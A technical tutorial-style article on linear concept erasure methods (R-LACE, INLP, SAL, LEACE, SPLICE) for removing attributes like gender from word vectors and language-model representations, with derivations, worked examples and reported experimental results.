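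Shao and colleagues report that a linear classifier kept perfect accuracy on the GloVe gender data after they deleted one direction, and fell to 50.2% after they deleted two. This is odd, because the cross-covariance matrix for a centred binary label has rank 1, and its one direction is the difference between the class means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed to delete only that direction on GloVe.

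Missing centring would explain the discrepancy, though this is an inference from the numbers. If there is a column of zeros and ones for each class and the averages are not subtracted, the matrix has rank 2 and its two directions span the two class means. When the class means are close together relative to their distance from the origin, the leading direction lies near the average of all the words, which carries little information about gender. The difference between the classes disappears only when the second direction is also removed.

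Removing even two of 300 dimensions does little damage, as the similarity tests show. After SAL, the correlation with the human ratings in SimLex-999 rose from 0.37 to 0.39, and on three other sets of ratings it changed by at most 0.01. INLP's 35 rounds had raised the SimLex-999 correlation much more. SAL hides gender from a linear classifier with almost no such rise, which supports the view of Haghighatkhah and colleagues that INLP's gain came mostly from losing dimensions.

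## R-LACE: the game for classifiers, relaxed and tested

The exact solutions cover squared loss and covariance, but most people who test for a concept train a classifier with cross-entropy loss. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns the score $s$ into a probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the label is 1. Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Ravfogel and colleagues did not find a closed-form solution to the erasure game for this loss, so their method, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), searches for a projection with gradient steps. R-LACE can also use other convex losses, such as the hinge loss of an SVM.

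The loss that the eraser can force has an upper bound here too. A predictor can always ignore the representation and give every example the same probability. When the two labels are equally common, the best such predictor has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ per example, so no projection can push the best predictor's loss any higher. A projection that reaches this bound on the data has hidden the concept from every linear predictor, however the search found it.

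### From projections to the Fantope

A projection that deletes $K$ dimensions subtracts from each vector its component in some $K$-dimensional subspace. Let $Q$ be the matrix that computes this component, so that the predictor receives $(I-Q)x$. $Q$ is also a projection, with eigenvalue 1 for the $K$ directions to be deleted and 0 for the other $D-K$.

A gradient step breaks this pattern, usually turning the zeros and ones into numbers such as 0.04 or 0.97. R-LACE accepts such matrices during the search. It replaces the non-convex set of projections with its convex hull, the Fantope:

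$$\mathcal{F}_K = \{\,Q : Q = Q^\top,\quad 0 \preceq Q \preceq I,\quad \operatorname{tr} Q = K\,\}.$$

The middle condition requires every eigenvalue to lie between 0 and 1. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so they must add up to $K$, and the eraser can spread this total over the directions. An eigenvalue of 0.3 shrinks the component along its direction by 30%.

In two dimensions with $K = 1$, the Fantope is a disc. Every symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix with trace 1 has the form

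$$Q = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1+a & b \\ b & 1-a \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are $\tfrac12\big(1 \pm \sqrt{a^2+b^2}\big)$. They lie between 0 and 1 exactly when $a^2 + b^2 \leq 1$. The true projections form the rim of the disc, and the centre is the matrix that halves every vector. In the two-feature example, deleting the optimal direction $(1, 0)$ corresponds to the rim point $a = 1$, $b = 0$, and INLP's first choice, $(2, -1)$, corresponds to $a = 0.6$, $b = -0.8$. A search confined to projections has to follow the rim from one to the other, whereas R-LACE can cut across the disc.

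The R-LACE paper defines its projections as those that delete $k$ dimensions, which have trace $D-k$, but it gives their convex hull as the Fantope with trace $k$. The eigenvalues plotted in an appendix indicate which matrix was trained. On the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors with $k = 6$, six eigenvalues are close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. Multiplying the data by that matrix would keep six dimensions and delete 294, so it must describe the removed subspace, as $Q$ does here. The matrix $I - Q$ lies in the Fantope with trace $D-k$, and the game is the same whether it is written with $Q$ or $I - Q$.

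### The algorithm

Let $s_n = \theta^\top (I-Q)x_n$ be the predictor's score for example $n$, with labels $y_n$ coded as 0 and 1. Both players' gradients depend on the same vector,

$$r = \sum_n \big(y_n - \sigma(s_n)\big)\,x_n ,$$

which adds up the representations in the current batch, each weighted by the predictor's error on it. If the two labels are equally common and the predictor gives every example a probability of one half, $r$ points along the cross-covariance. As the predictor improves, $r$ shrinks and turns towards whatever the predictor has not yet explained.

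One round of R-LACE, with step size $\alpha$, goes as follows:

1. The predictor takes a gradient step to lower the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha (I-Q)\,r$.
2. The eraser takes a gradient step to raise it: $Q \leftarrow Q + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(\theta r^\top + r\theta^\top\big)$, with $r$ recomputed for the new weights.
3. The algorithm replaces $Q$ with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

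The factor of one half in step 2 comes from averaging the gradient with its transpose, which keeps $Q$ symmetric.

Step 3 leaves the eigenvectors of $Q$ alone and changes only the eigenvalues. It subtracts one number $\gamma$ from all of them, raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. The value of $\gamma$ has to make the new eigenvalues add up to $K$. Suppose that $K = 2$ and that a gradient step has produced the eigenvalues 1.5, 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1. Clipping without a shift would give 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2.4. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the result is 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 1.6. Halfway between, $\gamma = 0.2$ gives

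$$(1.3,\ 0.7,\ 0.3,\ -0.3) \;\to\; (1,\ 0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0),$$

which adds up to exactly 2. The algorithm finds $\gamma$ by this kind of repeated halving. The total can only fall as $\gamma$ grows, so the search is easy. The expensive part is the eigendecomposition of a $D \times D$ matrix in every round, at a cost that grows roughly with the cube of $D$.

R-LACE alternates after every step, so it uses different information from INLP, which waits until its classifier has converged. In the two-feature example, if R-LACE starts with $\theta = 0$ and $Q = I/2$, the first predictor step points along $(1, 0)$, the cross-covariance, because a predictor with zero weights improves fastest in that direction. The eraser's next step then removes more of $(1, 0)$, which is the optimal direction to remove. If the predictor had trained to convergence first, its weights would have turned to $(2, -1)$. The published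 algorithm starts from random values and uses small batches, so its path is less direct.

The loss during training does not reliably show how well $Q$ hides the concept, because the predictor may not yet have adapted to the current $Q$. In the GloVe experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore froze $Q$ after every 1,000 batches, trained the predictor to convergence and recorded its loss. They kept the $Q$ that produced the highest loss. They ran the training for 50,000 rounds with batches of 128 words and a step size of 0.005.

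At the end, the algorithm rounds $Q$ to a true projection by setting its $K$ largest eigenvalues to 1 and the others to 0. The eraser is $P = I - Q$. The paper's pseudocode keeps the "first" $D-K$ eigenvectors, which is correct for $Q$ if the list starts with the smallest eigenvalue. The user must choose $K$, and the paper recommends the smallest value that maximizes the loss.

### The convexity error

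Ravfogel and colleagues identify the set of projections as the only source of non-convexity in the game. They argue that replacing this set with the Fantope therefore makes the game concave for the eraser and convex for the predictor. Such games have a solution that does not depend on who moves first, and some algorithms are guaranteed to find it.

The claim is wrong. The score $\theta^\top(I-Q)x$ is linear in $Q$, and cross-entropy is convex in the score, so the loss that the eraser maximizes is still convex in $Q$ when $\theta$ is fixed. Because the relaxed game is convex for both players, no minimax theorem guarantees that the order of moves is irrelevant, and nothing guarantees that the search converges to the best projection.

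The two-feature example shows how the search can fail. With squared loss for simplicity, let $Q = I/2$ and $\theta = (4/3, -2/3)$. The eraser halves every vector, but the predictor has doubled its weights to compensate, so its predictions match those of ordinary regression on the original features. Its errors have no covariance with either feature, so $r = 0$ and neither player moves, even though nothing has been erased. In a concave–convex game, such a stationary point would be a solution. Here it is the worst possible outcome for the eraser, although random variation between batches would tend to push the players away from it.

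An appendix of the paper also describes the problem as maximizing a single concave function of the matrix, the best predictor's loss after the matrix is applied. The example contradicts this too. Deleting $(1, 0)$ leaves the best predictor with an error of 1, and deleting $(0, 1)$ leaves it with an error of $1/2$. If the function were concave, its value at the midpoint between these two erasers would be at least $3/4$. But the midpoint is again the matrix that halves every vector, and the best predictor's error there is only $1/3$.

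Partial removal hides nothing from a predictor that can use large weights. If $Q$ has an eigenvalue of 0.9 along some direction, a tenth of the component remains, and the predictor can compensate by multiplying its weight by ten. Only directions with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 are removed completely, and because $Q$ has trace $K$, there are at most $K$ of them. The best matrix in the Fantope therefore hides no more than the best true projection. Enlarging the set of allowed moves leaves the value the eraser can reach when it moves first unchanged, but it does not make the problem concave.

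Ravfogel and colleagues present the six eigenvalues near 1 as evidence that the approximation is tight. These eigenvalues do suggest that the final rounding changes little. But convexity, which also removes the guarantee of convergence, would by itself tend to produce them, whether or not the resulting projection is a good one. A convex function on a convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point, and the extreme points of the Fantope are the true projections, so gradient ascent against a given predictor tends to drive the eigenvalues towards 0 and 1.

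Retraining a classifier after the rounding gives better evidence. "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" reports that the objective did not converge smoothly, and notes that alternating gradient steps can circle around a solution even in concave–convex games. In all its experiments, however, a long enough run at some point produced a matrix against which a retrained predictor scored only majority accuracy on the development data. Training stopped there, and that matrix was kept. One can check this kind of success directly, without a theorem about the search. A failed run would be harder to interpret, since the cause could be a poor search or too small a $K$.

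### Word vectors

On the GloVe data, Ravfogel and colleagues ran R-LACE and INLP five times each for every removed rank from 1 to 20, and tested the result with a new logistic regression classifier. After R-LACE, accuracy was close to 50% at every rank, including rank 1. INLP had not reached majority accuracy after removing 20 dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed only 14 rounds of INLP on the same word vectors, so the exact number depends on details such as the classifier and its training, but in both experiments INLP had to remove far more than one dimension.

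The single deleted direction also accounts for much of the visible grouping by gender. Ravfogel and colleagues clustered the word vectors with K-means and scored how well the clusters matched the gender labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The original vectors scored 1.0. The score fell sharply after R-LACE removed one dimension, and fell less after one round of INLP or after deleting one principal component, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

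The WEAT scores, also measured after removing one dimension, fell by about half with R-LACE and by about a third with INLP:

| Association with male and female names | Original $d$ | R-LACE $d$ (p-value) | INLP $d$ (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and art | 1.57 | 0.80 (0.062) | 1.10 (0.016) |
| Professions and family | 1.69 | 0.78 (0.072) | 1.15 (0.007) |
| Science and art | 1.63 | 0.77 (0.073) | 1.03 (0.022) |

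R-LACE raises the p-values just above the customary threshold of 0.05, but the effect sizes are near 0.8, so a good part of each association remains. Linear guardedness does not require these scores to fall to zero, because WEAT compares words with a particular set of male and female names, and those names can differ along directions that R-LACE has not deleted. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages INLP, which is not expected to finish removing the concept in one round.

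R-LACE did little damage to word meaning. The correlation with the human ratings in SimLex-999 fell from 0.399 to 0.392, compared with 0.395 after one round of INLP. The paper also lists the three nearest neighbours of 15 randomly chosen words before and after erasure. Three of these 45 neighbours changed. For example, "sunday" replaced "saturday" as a neighbour of "afternoon". Haghighatkhah and colleagues found the same proportion of changes, 8 in 120, after deleting the difference between the class means, though both samples are small.

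After R-LACE, two nonlinear classifiers, an SVM with an RBF kernel and a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, still each predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" therefore advises feeding the erased vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. Hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers requires a different eraser, for example one that works in a kernel feature space.

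### Biographies

The Bias in Bios experiments represented each biography by the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a marker at the start of the text. PCA reduced these vectors from 768 to 300 dimensions. R-LACE was trained on the first 100,000 biographies and tested on all 98,344 in the test set. One experiment used BERT as Google had trained it, with its weights frozen, and another used a BERT first fine-tuned to predict professions. Both retrained the final linear layer, which predicts the profession, after erasing gender.

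The table below gives Ravfogel and colleagues' results at ranks 1 and 100. The last two columns show the averaged true-positive-rate gap and the correlation between the gap and the share of women in a profession.

| Model | Eraser | Removed rank | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Averaged gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | none | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 | 0.813 |
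| Frozen | R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| Frozen | R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 | 0.615 |
| Frozen | INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 | 0.816 |
| Frozen | INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 | 0.604 |
| Fine-tuned | none | 0 | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 | 0.810 |
| Fine-tuned | R-LACE | 1 | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 | 0.794 |
| Fine-tuned | R-LACE | 100 | 54.3% | 85.0% | 0.115 | 0.792 |
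| Fine-tuned | INLP | 1 | 93.5% | 85.1% | 0.122 | 0.808 |
| Fine-tuned | INLP | 100 | 53.0% | 85.0% | 0.113 | 0.797 |

When R-LACE removes one dimension from frozen BERT's representations, gender accuracy falls to 53.5%, the same as always guessing the majority gender, and profession accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. One round of INLP barely affects gender accuracy, and 100 rounds lower profession accuracy by seven points.

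R-LACE lost less than two points of accuracy in a setting where it also deleted 100 of the 300 dimensions, so the number of deleted dimensions does not by itself explain INLP's loss of accuracy. A plausible reason for the difference is that once R-LACE has hidden gender by deleting one dimension, the choice of the other 99 has little effect on its objective, so they may end up in directions that matter little for either task. INLP instead keeps removing directions that still predict gender, and in this dataset those are likely to predict profession too.

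On the fine-tuned model, INLP also needed about 100 rounds to hide gender, but they barely lowered profession accuracy. Removing one dimension with R-LACE brought gender accuracy to within about a point of the majority score.

### Fairness and the adversarial baselines

INLP does slightly better than R-LACE on the fairness measures in some settings. On frozen BERT, R-LACE at rank 1 narrows the averaged gap from 0.145 to 0.109, while 100 rounds of INLP narrow it to 0.099 and also produce the lowest correlation with the share of women. R-LACE at rank 100 comes close to INLP on both measures. A linear classifier already couldn't predict gender after R-LACE removed one dimension, so better linear erasure across the whole dataset can't explain the further narrowing between ranks 1 and 100. It may come from removing gender information within individual professions, or just from removing more dimensions.

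On the fine-tuned model, erasure hardly changed fairness. The averaged gap fell from 0.123 to between 0.113 and 0.117 for the three erasers that hid gender, with a standard deviation of around 0.01 over five runs. The correlation moved by less than 0.02, again within the variation between runs. The ICML abstract's claim that the method effectively mitigates bias in the output layers of deep, nonlinear classifiers rests mostly on results from the frozen model, where the profession classifier is a logistic regression on top of BERT.

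"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" also compared post hoc erasure with training a network to hide gender from the start. BERT was fine-tuned to predict professions with a gradient-reversal layer, a technique Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015. A second classifier learns to predict gender from BERT's vectors, and the layer flips the sign of that classifier's gradient on the way back into BERT, so that BERT learns to make gender harder to predict. The second classifier was linear in one version and a neural network with one hidden layer of 300 units in another.

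The method seemed to work during training, when the gender classifier's accuracy always fell below 55%. But a newly trained classifier then recovered gender with 99.2% accuracy for the linear version and 99.6% for the neural network version, both higher than the 96.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The averaged gap did not shrink either, at 0.124 and 0.128. Elazar and Goldberg had seen a similar but less severe failure in 2018. BERT had apparently learned to defeat one particular classifier, which is much easier than removing the information. R-LACE also trains its eraser against a predictor that may lag behind, but it regularly retrains the predictor to convergence, which protects it from accepting such a result.

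### Images

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE to photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, because people can see what a projection changes in an image but not in a word vector. They shrank each photograph to 50 by 50 pixels in greyscale and used the 2,500 brightness values as the representation, without a neural network. They erased six concepts, one at a time: glasses, smile, moustache, beard, baldness and hat. In every case, removing one dimension brought a linear classifier to within one percentage point of majority accuracy.

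Erasing "smile" blurred the area around the mouth. Erasing "glasses" put something like dark glasses on every face. This still counts as successful erasure, because the method only requires that the labels become unpredictable, and it is hard to tell who originally wore glasses when everyone seems to wear them. The deleted direction is a 2,500-pixel pattern, and the projection sets every photograph's component along that pattern to zero. Whether zero looks more like a face with glasses or one without depends on the data. "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" notes that the method does not necessarily add the concept to every image.

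### A more general objective

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, derive the erasure criteria of R-LACE, INLP, LEACE and several other methods as special cases of one framework. They give each concept a score, the loss of the best constant guess minus the loss of the best trained predictor. A second set of scores measures how much harder it is to predict one concept after erasing another. The framework summarizes both sets in a topological diagram, and a user edits a representation by specifying the diagram it should have. Setting a concept's score to zero requires a representation on which no predictor of the chosen type beats a constant guess. With logistic regression as the predictor, this is the optimum R-LACE's eraser is trained to reach.

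The more general objective can also require preserving other concepts, which R-LACE's objective does not. Pont and Garth reduced all representations to 128 dimensions and measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is correlated with the type of bird, R-LACE lowered this accuracy from 56.5% to 14.6%. When they first trained a transformation to separate the unwanted concept from the task and then applied R-LACE, it was 74.7%. On their Bias in Bios task, it was 78.8% with no erasure, 59.5% with R-LACE alone and 81.6% with the transformation added. INLP and LEACE alone also scored 59.5%, so the loss seems to come more from the overlap between gender and profession than from the way R-LACE searches for its projection.

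## Why one direction is enough for a binary concept

*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness depends only on the class means, so when a concept has two labels, the direction to delete is the difference between their means. R-LACE searches for this direction with gradient steps, but it can be computed directly from the two means. The result also holds for cross-entropy loss, for which Ravfogel and colleagues had found no closed-form solution.

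### The equal-means theorem

Let $p_j$ be the share of examples in class $j$, $\mu_j$ the mean representation in that class and $\mu$ the mean over all classes. The theorem says that the following conditions are equivalent:

- Under every convex loss, no linear predictor $Wx + b$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
- Every class mean $\mu_j$ equals $\mu$.
- The cross-covariance between the representation and the labels is zero.

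The last two are the same statement in different notation. If $z_j$ is 1 for members of class $j$ and 0 for everyone else, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z_j) = p_j(\mu_j - \mu).$$

To show that equal means defeat the predictor, the proof uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class $j$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Wx+b,\, j) \mid \text{class } j\big] \;\geq\; \ell(W\mu_j + b,\, j).$$

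If every $\mu_j$ equals $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs $W\mu + b$ for every input. Every linear predictor therefore has a loss at least as high as that of some constant predictor.

The converse needs only one convex loss under which unequal means help the predictor, and cross-entropy is such a loss. With two labels coded as 0 and 1, the best constant guess gives everyone the probability $p_1$. At that guess, where the weights are zero, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

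$$-\mathbb{E}[(z - p_1)\,x] = -\operatorname{Cov}(x, z).$$

If the cross-covariance isn't zero, a small step along it lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not optimal.

Some convex losses, such as the hinge loss of an SVM, are less sensitive to differences between the class means. If one class is much larger than the other, a constant can remain the best linear predictor under hinge loss even when the means differ slightly. Equal means are sufficient, but not always necessary, to prevent a linear SVM from doing better than a constant.

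### Counting the dimensions

A linear eraser multiplies each representation by a matrix $P$, which changes the cross-covariance matrix from $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to $P\Sigma_{XZ}$. This product is zero exactly when $P$ maps every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. The minimum number of dimensions the eraser must remove is therefore the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$.

With $k$ classes, the matrix has $k$ columns, $p_j(\mu_j - \mu)$. They add up to zero because $\mu$ is the weighted average of the class means, so at most $k-1$ of them are independent. A binary concept has one independent column, along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. Three classes need two directions, or only one if their means lie on a line.

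INLP removed far more dimensions than this. Elazar and colleagues used it to erase 41 types of grammatical dependency and deleted 738 dimensions, when 40 would have been enough. *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, while INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict part of speech with above-majority accuracy.

A concept can also consist of continuous numbers, though the guarantee then covers only squared loss. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) gives the corresponding bound of $N$ dimensions for $N$ continuous concepts. In an extreme case from *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), the concept is an entire embedding from another model and the cross-covariance matrix is invertible. The only linear eraser that satisfies the condition then maps every vector to zero, even though some of the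 covariances are small, because it must remove every direction along which the concept covaries with the representation.

### R-LACE with and without an intercept

If R-LACE's predictor has an intercept $b$ and the eraser deletes one direction, the eraser can raise the loss no higher than $-p_1\log p_1 - p_0 \log p_0$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the class shares. This is the loss from predicting $p_1$ for every input. Deleting the mean difference, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, reaches this bound. Deleting any other single direction leaves part of the difference in place, and a logistic regression can use it to beat the constant guess. The mean difference is therefore the game's only exact solution. This also holds for unbalanced classes, because the cross-covariance is $p_1p_0(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ and the class shares affect only its length.

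The near-50% accuracy that R-LACE reached on GloVe after removing one dimension is what the exact solution would give.

Ravfogel and colleagues write the predictor's score as $\theta^\top P x$, without an intercept. The only constant guess available to such a predictor is a probability of one half. Setting the gradient at zero weights to zero shows that the eraser must now delete

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z - \tfrac12)\,x\big] = p_1p_0(\mu_1 - \mu_0) + \tfrac12(p_1 - p_0)\,\mu .$$

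The second term is zero if the classes are equally common or the data are centred. Otherwise it turns the deleted direction towards the average vector.

Suppose that 80% of the examples have label 1 and that the class means are $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$. The formula gives a direction parallel to $(5, 9)$, but the means differ along $(1, 0)$. Deleting $(5, 9)$ leaves the feature $9x_1 - 5x_2$. If the spread within each class is the same as in the two-feature example, the class means are 2.81 standard deviations apart along this feature, compared with 2.83 along the best feature before erasure. A classifier with an intercept can therefore still recover almost all of the concept, even though the erasure works against every predictor without one.

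This problem would hardly show up in the main R-LACE experiments. The two GloVe labels are equally common, the gender split in the biographies is close to even, and the biography representations went through PCA before erasure, which normally centres the data.

### What a search could still offer

A search is useful when the user allows fewer dimensions to be deleted than the theorem requires. If ten classes have means that span nine directions, deleting three cannot give linear guardedness, so some differences between the classes must remain. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) would delete the three leading singular directions, but these may not be the three whose removal hurts a logistic regression most. R-LACE could search for a better three, but its published experiments don't test whether it finds them, because they use only binary concepts.

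A search could also handle requirements that the theorem doesn't cover, such as keeping other concepts predictable. R-LACE's objective measures only how well the concept is hidden, so a user would first have to add such a requirement to it.

### The smallest change that removes the concept

Mean projection, the method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, removes the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ by orthogonal projection. The theorem guarantees that this gives linear guardedness. It guarantees the same for SAL, provided that SAL removes as many directions as the rank of the cross-covariance matrix.

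Orthogonal projections are not the erasers that change the representations least, however. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in the subspace it keeps, but if it deletes $c$, that subspace has to be the one perpendicular to $c$. The theorem specifies only what the eraser must delete, not where the points land, so a projection can delete $c$ and keep a different subspace. A projection that does so is called an oblique projection, because it does not move points at right angles to the subspace it keeps.

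Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) picks the map with the smallest mean squared change among all maps of the form $Px + b$ that give linear guardedness:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mu), \qquad W = \big(\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{+}.$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the data, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and it is the ordinary inverse when $\Sigma$ is invertible.

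For a binary concept with cross-covariance $c$ and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\theta^\top(x - \mu)}{\theta^\top c}\,c, \qquad \theta = \Sigma^{-1}c .$$

The vector $\theta$ holds the regression weights, and its direction is the one INLP removes in its first round under squared loss. LEACE uses $\theta$ to measure how much of the concept a vector appears to contain, then subtracts that amount along $c$. INLP uses $\theta$ for both steps, and mean projection uses $c$ for both.

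In the running example, $c = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (2/3, -1/3)$, so LEACE maps

$$(x_1, x_2) \;\mapsto\; \big(\tfrac12 x_2,\; x_2\big).$$

It replaces the first feature, $x_1$, with $\tfrac12 x_2$, its best linear estimate from the second feature, which has no covariance with the concept. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, which is $2 - 1 + \tfrac12 = 1.5$. Mean projection replaces $x_1$ with zero, for a mean squared change of 2. Both maps reduce the rank by 1, and both outputs contain exactly the information in $x_2$.

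The mean squared change to the representations is $c^\top\Sigma c / c^\top c$ for an orthogonal projection and $c^\top c / c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c$ for LEACE. The two are equal only when $c$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which is also the condition for INLP to finish in one round. Whitened data always satisfy this condition. *MidSteer* (2026) uses this fact to connect LEACE with steering, which edits a generative model's activations along a concept's direction. On data with zero mean and unit covariance, steering to delete a concept is the same as LEACE.

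LEACE also minimizes the mean squared change under any inner product, including those that weight some directions more than others. Each coordinate can be treated as a separate regression problem, so the weights don't alter any coordinate's best solution.

Oracle LEACE, a variant that requires the true label for each new vector, can make an even smaller change. It subtracts from $x$ the part that a regression on the label predicts. In the running example, it replaces $x_1$ with $x_1 - z$, so the mean squared change is 1 and no dimension is lost.

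An oblique projection can lengthen vectors, whereas an orthogonal projection never does. For example, LEACE maps $(0, 1)$ to $(1/2, 1)$. The LEACE paper reports that applying the method at every layer of a language model sometimes made the hidden states grow until the computation failed. The paper fixes this by mixing the LEACE matrix with SAL's orthogonal projection just enough to stop the total variance from increasing. The mixture still gives linear guardedness, because any weighted average of two matrices that map $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero also maps it to zero.

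Classes with equal means can still differ in how they are spread, and a nonlinear classifier can use those differences. *MANCE* (2026) therefore applies LEACE only as the first stage of a nonlinear eraser.

### Comparisons with the earlier methods

*LEACE* compared the methods on BERT's last-layer representations of the biographies, testing INLP and R-LACE at eight settings that removed between 1 and 100 dimensions. LEACE, which removed one dimension, was the only method to reduce gender accuracy to the level of guessing while changing the vectors only slightly. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. The paper puts LEACE's speed advantage at roughly a factor of 100 but reports no timings. That figure is plausible because LEACE needs only means and covariances, which it can accumulate in one pass through the data, while R-LACE computes an eigendecomposition in each of thousands of rounds.

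After LEACE, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the averaged true-positive-rate gap shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158, undoing much of the improvement in fairness. The 77.3% and 0.084 figures therefore appear to come from the original classifier.

Retraining also removes most of the difference between erasers. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections delete the same subspace, a linear classifier retrained without regularization on the output of either makes the same predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. In the running example, mean projection outputs $(0, x_2)$ and LEACE outputs $(x_2/2, x_2)$, so a new classifier can reach the same score on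 either by adjusting its weights. For such a classifier, mean projection, LEACE and an exactly solved R-LACE at rank 1 are interchangeable. The choice of eraser matters when the classifier is frozen or when regularization penalizes large weights.

A language model is a frozen network of this kind, and LEACE clearly did less damage to language models than SAL. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank left the loss at 0.69. LEACE also increased the loss less than SAL in the other six models tested.

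### Preserving information about a task

LEACE keeps the overall change small, but it doesn't know which information matters to the user. Holstege and colleagues add a second constraint. Their method, which they call SPLICE and later papers call SPLINCE, also keeps the covariance between the representation and a chosen task label exactly as it was:

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY},$$

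where $Y$ is the task label. Among the maps that satisfy both constraints, SPLICE picks the one with the smallest mean squared change, again in closed form.

Suppose a task label in the running example has covariance $(1, 1)$ with the two features. LEACE changes this to $(1/2, 1)$. SPLICE keeps it at $(1, 1)$ by mapping $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, but its mean squared change to the features is 2, the same as for mean projection. The output still contains only $x_2$, so a retrained, unregularized classifier performs the same with SPLICE as with LEACE.

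If the concept and the task covary with the representation along the same direction, no map can delete the concept's direction and preserve the task's. When the directions differ, a map can do both, but *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that preserving the task's direction exactly requires stretching some vector by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This bound grows as the directions get closer, from 2.3 at $\rho = 0.9$ to 7.1 at $\rho = 0.99$.

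Holstege and colleagues trained regularized classifiers to recognise biographies of professors after erasing gender, and toxic comments after erasing the language they were written in. They varied how strongly the erased concept was correlated with the task label in training, then tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. As the correlation grew, SPLICE did better than LEACE and SAL, overall and in the worst group.

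They also erased gender stereotypes from the last layer of three Llama models, while trying to preserve factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means the score has no influence.

| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
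|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three erasers nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE preserved the most influence from factual gender. With SPLICE, however, factual gender became a stronger cue than before in the two Llama 2 models and a weaker one in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance exactly therefore does not keep the model's behaviour unchanged. SPLICE also sometimes fails in a network's middle layers. Holstege and colleagues say they lack a theory of when preserving the covariance helps, and warn that SPLICE can distort the vectors because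 it prioritises the task covariance over keeping changes small.

### Fitting the eraser on few samples

The theorem concerns the true class means, but in practice an eraser has to estimate them. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* measures the effect of estimation error on artificial data with 1,024 independent, normally distributed features, where the label is the sign of the first one. Deleting that feature would remove the concept completely. The experiment deleted the direction of the difference between class means estimated from a sample, then trained and tested a new classifier on other data. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, was 0.881 when the eraser had 100 samples and still 0.572 when it had 8,000, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

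A rough calculation explains the first result. The true mean difference has a squared length of about 2.5. With $n$ samples divided equally between the classes, the estimation error has an expected squared length of about $4D/n$. This is 0.5 for $n = 8{,}000$ but 41 for $n = 100$, so the direction deleted with 100 samples is mostly noise.

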